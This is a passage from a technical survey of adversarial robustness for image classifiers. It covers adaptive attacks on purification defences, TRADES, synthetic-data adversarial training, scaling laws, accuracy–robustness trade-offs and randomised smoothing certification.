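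BPDA sometimes needed adjusting too. One purifier repeatedly changes an image to make the network's predictions on altered copies of it agree. If BPDA treats this whole loop as the identity function, it uses only the gradient at the final image. Croce and colleagues averaged that gradient with those at the intermediate images, which pushed every stage of the purification towards a wrong label. After 1,000 steps of this attack, accuracy was 3.7%.

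They recommend using several black-box attacks to check that an adaptive defence is more robust than its base network. This is often easier than differentiating through the adaptive part, and it would have exposed the defence that only raises confidence.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to get robustness from the classifier itself, without a separate purifier. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), they feed a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combine predictions from several of its layers. It should be hard to fool all the resolutions and layers at once with a small perturbation.

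*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used adaptive attacks and concluded that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions masked its gradients. In 2025, Fort replied in a note that the attacks had implementation errors and that some perturbations exceeded the stated budget.

This objection is serious but easy to check. An attacker should save the adversarial images, subtract the originals and report the largest change to any value. The attacker should also run the saved images through the complete defence again, in case the attack program altered them after its last check.

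### A 2026 claim without adversarial training

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than the leading network on RobustBench. The units of its network are small rotating vectors that influence their neighbours over several steps. Neighbouring units are meant to correct one that has been disturbed. Before learning the class labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. The paper reports that training used 358 times less computation than the leading adversarially trained models.

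The vectors start in random positions, so the paper uses AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with 20 random draws per attack step. This version runs only the two Auto-PGD attacks. The paper also tries PGD, Square Attack and a transfer attack generated on a ResNet-50.

| Test | Rotating units alone | With predictive pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.99% | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 64.98% | 76.63% |
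| PGD, 100 steps, five draws | not reported | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | not reported | 81.81% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

The transfer attack beat the white-box attacks by more than five points on the full model, which is one of the five warning signs of misleading gradients. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the result further. It treats Square Attack's poor performance as somewhat reassuring, but gradient-free attacks often do badly against randomised models.

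The gain from pretraining also depends on the attack, at 11.7 points under AutoAttack but only 3.5 under the transfer attack. Without pretraining, the white-box attack was stronger than the transfer attack, as expected. Pretraining may therefore have made the gradients less useful to an attacker as well as making the network somewhat more robust.

The network is very sensitive to the number of dimensions in each vector. With two, it has the robustness shown in the table. With four, clean accuracy rises to 92.1% and robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. The paper suggests that the extra dimensions let perturbations escape the influence of neighbouring units. It may also be that only the two-dimensional version obstructs the attack. Transfer attacks on both versions would help distinguish between these explanations.

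A comparison with DiffPure does little to support the claim. The paper compares its 76.63% with DiffPure's 71.29% under the same type of attack, on a larger classifier. Lee and Kim had already reduced that version of DiffPure to 51.1% with 200 steps of PGD. A randomised defence that beats DiffPure under AutoAttack may be harder for AutoAttack to attack without being more robust.

Nobody has broken this defence in the published tests, but its robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, three points below the leader on RobustBench. That upper limit comes from a mild attack, because the substitute model was a ResNet-50, which is very different from the network under test. A separately trained copy of the same network would make a better substitute. The paper also describes a version without randomness that scores 76.81%. Researchers could test this version with the full AutoAttack suite and with attacks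 designed for its repeated updates.

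## Getting more robustness from adversarial training

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept about 46% accuracy in their own tests, and AutoAttack later lowered that to 44.04%. By 2024 the best adversarially trained network kept 73.71% under AutoAttack, using the same basic method. More than half of the improvement came from synthetic training images, and the rest from better-tuned training, larger networks and a few changes to the loss and the weights.

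### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts. One is the share of images it gets wrong without any attack. The other is the share it gets right but that lie so close to a boundary between classes that an allowed perturbation changes the label. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

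L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for an image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a second list of probabilities, q, differs from a first, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The first term of the TRADES loss is low when the network labels the clean image correctly. The second is low when an attack cannot change the network's output much, whether or not that output is correct. β sets the weight of the second term.

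Suppose there are only two classes, and compare two networks on one image.

| Network | True class, clean image | True class, attacked image | Loss at β = 0.5 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 0.33 | 2.83 |
| B | 70% | 60% | 0.37 | 0.49 |

With β = 0.5, training favours network A, which is more confident on the clean image but wrong under attack. With β = 6, it favours network B, which is right in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised its accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6%.

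Zhang and colleagues add a very small amount of random noise to the clean image before the first PGD step of the attack inside TRADES. Without the noise, the two lists of probabilities would be identical, so the divergence would be at its minimum and its gradient would be zero.

Most of the large lead that TRADES first showed over plain PGD training came from stopping at a better point in training, as Rice and colleagues had found. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) used early stopping for both methods and measured robust accuracy of 51.91% for TRADES and 50.80% for plain PGD training. TRADES was also about two points less accurate on clean images. Plain PGD training with a slightly larger perturbation budget, 9.6/255, reached 51.81%, so TRADES adds about one point of robust accuracy at most.

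Other changes to the loss can make a network look more robust than it is. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with MART, a loss that gives extra weight to misclassified images, and it scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. However, Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, reports that a newer family of smooth losses beats TRADES on clean and robust accuracy.

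### Averaged weights and larger networks

The 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks to measure such changes one at a time. Weight averaging was the most useful of the small ones. The defender keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after every training step updates it by

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

With τ = 0.995, the copy θ′ is roughly an average of θ over the last few hundred steps. The defender trains θ as usual and uses θ′ to classify images. Averaging the weights added 1.41 points, more than TRADES did. The averaged weights also stayed close to their best accuracy for about 25 epochs, so early stopping was less likely to miss the peak.

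Replacing the ReLU units with SiLU, a smooth unit that outputs x/(1 + exp(−x)), added 0.80 points. Other smooth units did not help consistently.

Larger networks were more robust, and depth helped more than width. WideResNet-46-15 and WideResNet-28-20, where the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width, take about the same time to train, but the deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher. Combining TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU in a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights, gave a robust accuracy of 57.14%.

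### Extra images without labels

To be robust, a network has to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of an image. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argued that learning this consistency should not require labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones.
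3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

An ordinary classifier can do the second step because it only has to label clean images. Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. Accuracy under their strongest PGD attack rose from 55.4% for TRADES to 62.5%. When they trained on the same images without adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 0%.

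SVHN, a collection of house-number images, comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, so it can be used to test how much the missing labels matter. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with the images but not their labels, and 86.4% with both, so nearly all the benefit came from the images.

Carmon and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simple model in which each class is a cloud of random points. Earlier work had shown that training a robust classifier in this model takes far more examples than training an accurate one, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Their proof shows that the additional examples can all be unlabelled.

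The extra images have to resemble the original ones. When Gowal and colleagues increased the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy rose from 57.29% to 59.12%, but with a million it fell to 58.89%, probably because the later images fitted the ten classes less well. With 500,000 extra images and all their other changes, they reached a robust accuracy of 65.88%.

### Synthetic images

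Most tasks have no ready-made collection of similar images, and the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced it with synthetic images from a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They labelled the synthetic images with an ordinary classifier and used them alongside the real ones in adversarial training. Adding a million synthetic images raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 63.58%. With 100 million and longer training, robust accuracy reached 66.10%.

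A generator can help even when it has seen only the original training set. Gowal and colleagues argue that useful extra images must be varied and must not simply duplicate the training set. They tested this by finding each new image's nearest neighbour among real training images, real test images and other new images. For images blended by mixup, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. For images from the diffusion model, it was a training image 29% of the time and a test image equally often.

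The table shows robust accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 with a million synthetic images from different generators.

| Source of extra images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.44% |
| Random blurs with the average colours and shapes of each class | 55.37% |
| BigGAN | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 58.17% |
| Diffusion model | 60.73% |

Even blurry images improved robustness slightly. StyleGAN2 scored better than the diffusion model on a standard measure of image quality but improved robustness less, so the quality score alone does not predict how much a generator's images will help. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likewise found that, of three generators, only the diffusion model produced images that prevented robust overfitting.

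A better diffusion model improved robustness further. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept almost the same training method but used a newer diffusion model. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on a million of its images reached 63.35% robust accuracy, about the same as the earlier result with 100 million. With 50 million images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. Each epoch still processed 50,000 images, so a larger synthetic set did not make an epoch slower.

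Their settings are a sensible starting point for CIFAR-10:

- TRADES with β = 5, and ten attack steps of 2/255.
- Weight averaging with τ = 0.995, and SiLU units.
- Batches with 30% real images when there are a million synthetic ones, or 20% when there are more.
- For a set of one million, generate five million and keep the fifth that an ordinary classifier scores highest in each class.

### Scaling laws

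If more images and larger networks keep helping, one can ask how far they would go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict this from 238 training runs. Their networks had between 6 and 316 million weights, and trained on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and would be zero for a perfect generator. Their main formula for the loss on test images is

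loss = A/Nᵃ + B′/Dᵇ + E′

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. Neither affects E′, which is the lowest loss that this kind of training could ever reach. Image quality enters through the other two constants:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)ᵛ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)ᵘ

The fitted floor E′ was 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images. The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained with two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit.

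The fitted exponents imply that someone with ten times the computation should use about three times as many weights and three times as many images. By this standard, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network with less than a third of the weights on more images, and reached 71.59%. They trained their best network, WideResNet-94-16, on 300 million different synthetic images, using some more than once. It led RobustBench's April 2026 ranking, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

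The formula predicts that robustness will improve slowly and level off near 90% accuracy, even with unlimited computation and perfect images. Matching human accuracy, which the researchers also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, nearly a billion times fewer.

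These forecasts assume that the trend continues far beyond the range of the experiments, with images better than any generator has produced (the best had an FID of 1.65). The fit also covers only WideResNets trained with one method.

The plateau depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law with no floor, which predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations for the generator with an FID of 1.76, below the main formula's minimum of 0.56. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow progress at the scales current hardware can reach than for the exact height of the plateau.

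### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacks change what an image shows. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network and had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 classify them. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

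The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that definition, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, because the attack had turned the image into a recognisable picture of another class. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

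The paper's claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label is based on the average human error rate, not a count of invalid images. Some of that error is unrelated to the attack, because the same people also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions. The sample was tiny and came from the research team, so the agreement with the predicted plateau could be partly luck.

Invalid images also explain only part of the gap. By the researchers' definition, 1,902 of the images that fooled the network were valid, meaning they still showed the right class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

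A new defence with a reported robust accuracy above 90% at 8/255 would be doing better than the people in the study, which suggests that it was tested with a weak attack, as MimicDiffusion originally was.

### Vision transformers

WideResNets led the CIFAR-10 ranking for years, while vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, did worse. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) attributed this to a shortage of data and trained transformers on the 50 million synthetic images from Wang and colleagues. Their largest model, ViT-L/2, reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images.

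Adding synthetic images improved robustness the most. In shorter runs with the smaller ViT-B/2, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic. Using a larger model or training for longer helped less when done alone. Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% after 2,000 epochs. Switching to ViT-L/2 raised this to 72.17%, and tripling the epochs instead raised it to 72.52%. The record run trained the larger model for 10,000 epochs.

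Wu and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points over a 2023 network. Their gain over the result of Bartoldson and colleagues is 1.3 points. The 74.97% that Wu and colleagues report would have put their model first in RobustBench's April 2026 ranking, but the model was not in the top ten, so the figure comes from their own run of AutoAttack. It is still evidence that a forecast based on WideResNets need not hold for other designs.

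### How much each change added

The table puts these results in order. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under AutoAttack or a very similar set of attacks.

| Change | Source | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training as in 2017 | Croce and Hein | 44.04% | |
| Early stopping and retuned training | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 50.80% | 6.8 |
| TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 54.44% | 3.6 |
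| Seven times as many weights | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 57.14% | 2.7 |
| One million synthetic images | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 63.58% | 6.4 |
| 100 million, with longer training | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 66.10% | 2.5 |
| Better image generator | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | 4.6 |
| 300 million images and a larger network | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 3.0 |
| Vision transformer, 50 million images | Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | 1.3 |

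The four steps that involve synthetic images add up to 16.6 points. This breakdown is approximate, because several steps changed more than one thing and a different order would give different gains.

A new component should be compared with a well-trained network. In 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reported that its add-on module raised the accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%. A 2021 study by Gowal and colleagues had already reached 50.64% with a ResNet-18 and no extra images, using TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU. Adding 100 million synthetic images raised accuracy to 58.50%.

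### The cost of training

Bartoldson and colleagues worked out why an update with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The unit is one forward pass through the network. A normal backward pass counts as two, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the values inside the network. An ordinary update therefore takes three units. A TRADES update takes 27:

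| Part of the update | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass for the pixels only | 20 |
| Clean predictions, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Clean and attacked predictions, for the training loss | 2 |
| Backward pass for both sets of images | 4 |

Reusing the clean predictions would save one unit. Cutting the number of attack steps would save far more, but Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than about seven steps often produces masked gradients unless the defender takes special care.

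Training a modest network needs relatively little computation. In 2020 Gowal and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 without extra images in about an hour and a half on 32 cores of Google's TPU processors. The leading results need much more. At the speed assumed in the 3,000-year estimate, 10²¹ operations would take a single processor about four weeks. Wu and colleagues report 3.18 updates per second for ViT-L/2 on a large TPU system. At that rate, with 1,024 images per update and 50,000 per epoch, 10,000 epochs take about 43 hours.

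Someone who needs a fast classifier can use a smaller network and train it with more computation. The scaling formula predicts that a network with half the most efficient number of weights needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

### ImageNet

Adversarial training on ImageNet was still considered difficult in 2018 but has since become workable. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 that reached 68.74% accuracy on clean images and 44.44% under attack with a budget of 4/255. That budget is half the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results are not comparable. Designs have since changed, and Wu and colleagues note that transformer-based models lead RobustBench's ImageNet ranking.

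Synthetic images helped much less there. Adding them raised the ResNet-152 only to 45.30%, perhaps because ImageNet already has over a million training images.

Results on TinyImageNet, a smaller collection drawn from ImageNet, show that the generator's own training data matters. Wang and colleagues started from a robust accuracy of 21.56% at 8/255. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised it to 23.40%, while adding a million from one trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. The second generator was trained on many more real images, so part of its benefit comes from the extra data.

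In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion ordinary images. Ten times as much data was associated with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate, and ten times as many weights with a 13.4-point lower one. Larger models also tended to have larger training sets, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The attacks were visible changes such as geometric masks, blurring and altered styles, made without access to the model, so the results don't show how well these models would resist PGD or AutoAttack within a small perturbation budget.

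## What adversarial training does not protect, and when to use a certified defence

An adversarially trained classifier usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images than a similar network without that training. It also resists mainly the kind of perturbation it was trained on, and there is no proof that a better attack would fail. How much these limits matter depends on the attacker.

### The cost in clean accuracy

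Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much clean accuracy the 186 robust models in RobustBench's rankings lose. Comparing them with the best ordinary classifiers exaggerates the loss due to robustness, because those classifiers also have different designs. The last column of the table therefore covers only the robust models for which Bunzel found the clean accuracy of an ordinary classifier with exactly the same architecture.

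| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean | Mean robust | Mean loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 |

The ordinary networks in the first row typically reach 96% accuracy, so a loss of 7.9 points roughly triples their error rate. These averages include many old models, and the CIFAR-100 accuracy loss is based on only ten exact matches.

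The best current models lose less accuracy. The next table gives clean and robust accuracy from RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figures are for a transformer that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues checked on 1,000 images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

| Model | Dataset and budget | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
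| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS, an ensemble | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The leading CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. The gap would probably be wider if the ordinary network had the same size and training data. MixedNUTS recovers clean accuracy by adding an ordinary classifier to a robust WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. Alone, a network of that kind has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, so the combination gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robustness.

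### A task where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each input has d + 1 values:

- The first value equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d values comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

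Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Each weak value has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak value by −0.06y. The average then centres on −0.03y and gives the right label 0.1% of the time. The same attack moves the first value only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses this value alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

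Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the budget is at least 2η, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. In the 99% case, the classifier mislabels at most 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least 80% of the 5% whose first value is wrong right, by relying on the weak values instead of the first one. The attacker reverses the weak values of the other 95% of inputs, so each looks like an input from the opposite class whose first value is wrong. The classifier then mislabels at least 80% of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 20% of 95%, or 19%.

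More training data cannot help here, because the bound holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. On real images, however, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when the full training set was used.

### Features that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real images contain something like the weak values in this task. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels of ±1, a feature is useful if

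average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it stays useful under the worst allowed perturbation:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is positively correlated with the label on clean inputs but not under attack. In the constructed task, the average of y times a weak value is 0.03 before the attack and −0.03 after it. The same average for the first value falls only from 0.90 to 0.84.

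To test whether ordinary networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the dog as a cat.
3. Label the result "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on unmodified test images with their true labels.

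With new classes chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. In a stricter version, every image in a class got the same wrong label, so that all dogs were labelled as cats. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and score badly. The network trained on these labels still reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must contain patterns that help to classify real images.

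This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since separately trained networks learn similar patterns. Across five architectures, adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled those that learned most from the relabelled images. But the explanation is incomplete, because Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed without using non-robust features, and a network could not learn to classify from those.

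Adversarial training stops a network from relying on non-robust features, which explains why the network is less accurate on clean images. This loss need not be permanent, because the robust features might be enough by themselves if a network could learn them well.

### Whether a better method could remove the trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap the way the classes in the constructed task do. On CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance they measured between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220, about seven times the usual budget of 0.031. On SVHN it was 0.110.

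They then proved that if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that makes no mistakes under any perturbation up to r. It assigns an image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. The smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes is 0.212. If all possible images of different classes are at least that far apart, an image perturbed by up to 0.031 is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

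The proof does not give a practical method, because its classifier needs every possible image of each class, not just the training images. The measured distances may also be misleading. Some attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' best network turned test images into recognisable pictures of another class. Convincing images of different classes can therefore lie within 8/255 of each other, even if no such pair appears in the dataset. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also reports that classes are not well separated in the inner features of trained networks, across all the training methods, datasets and architectures tested.

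Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, which generalise poorly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped in some cases. It raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4% when used with TRADES on SVHN. It raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points when used with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

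Results since 2017 partly support Yang and colleagues. Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have risen together, so much of the early loss of clean accuracy came from the methods and the shortage of data. Small networks still show the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports one method with 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and another with 81.90% and 49.40%, both using a PreActResNet-18. A defender with a fixed dataset and a small network can expect to lose clean accuracy, whether or not a perfect classifier exists.

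### Perturbations the network did not train on

Adversarial training can protect against only a narrow range of changes. The MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues learned to compare pixels with thresholds, which removes changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, even if they affect all 784 pixels. The sum of such changes, known as the ℓ1 norm, can reach 235. Turning 20 black pixels white is a change with an ℓ1 norm of only 20, but the network doesn't remove it because each pixel crosses the threshold.

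Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the public challenge's limit on how much each pixel could change. Their attack, which keeps the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation small, produced adversarial examples with little visible distortion that transferred to the Madry network. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, found the same network highly vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations and to changes in a few pixels. They judged it not much better than rounding each pixel to black or white. The original claim covered only ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, so neither result refutes it.

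Changing a network's architecture can improve its robustness to attacks in norms it was not trained on. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced their networks' first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short series of convolutions. After ℓ∞ training, this improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and, even more, to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

A defender who expects several kinds of perturbation can include them all in the objective:

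min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over types k of max over δ allowed by type k of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The simplest way to train against several types of perturbation is to run a separate attack for each type and train on the perturbed image with the highest loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* instead combines them into a single attack, which at each step tries an update under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Either way, training against three norms takes about three times as many attack steps as training against one. The same weights also have to resist more perturbations, so the network's accuracy under any one norm will usually be lower than if it had trained on that norm alone.

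The test should report the worst case for each image rather than the average over attacks. *Auto-ART* found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across norms. It also cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, covering 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, where worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing. The strongest attacks in a collection largely determine worst-case accuracy, so it is weak evidence of how a model performs at one moderate budget.

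Some changes do not fit any small norm budget. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change many pixels by a large amount, yet people hardly notice (see *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, Engstrom et al., 2019). In tests by Nie and colleagues, training on ℓ∞ perturbations gave almost no protection against an attacker who moved pixels slightly. A sticker or patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but the attacker can give those pixels any colour, changing them by far more than 8/255. To protect against rotations or patches, a defender has to add them to the training attack and test against them separately.

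### Robust networks and human judgement

Tsipras and colleagues found that the input gradients of robust networks highlight features that people recognise, which suggested that these networks process images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this in 2026 with images designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. For each image, they assigned each classifier a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They then searched, without using gradients, for an image generator input that produced a picture each classifier would label as its target class with high confidence. Sixty people chose between the two classes for 1,008 of these images, with ten judgements per image.

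The four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers must match each answer, so the informative result is that none of the four did better than the rest.

A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, so a high robustness ranking is no reason to expect sensible answers on strange images. The images lie far outside the budget of 4/255, so the disagreement does not show that the classifiers failed at what they were trained to do.

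### Randomised smoothing

Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a method that works with any classifier, however large. The defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class.

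Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The prediction then cannot change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the defender can use the simpler bound R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

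The proof works because a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. However the classifier behaves, a perturbation of norm s leaves the most common class with a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ )

In the example, a perturbation of norm 0.2 can lower the probability from 90% to about 68% at worst. At a norm of 0.32, this lower bound reaches 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

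Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates a lower limit from samples. Even if the network assigns all 1,000 noisy copies to the same class, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.9931, which gives a radius of at most 0.62 when σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 0.95. Each copy needs its own pass through the network, so certification takes far more computation than ordinary classification. If no class is clearly the most common among the samples, the classifier should decline to answer.

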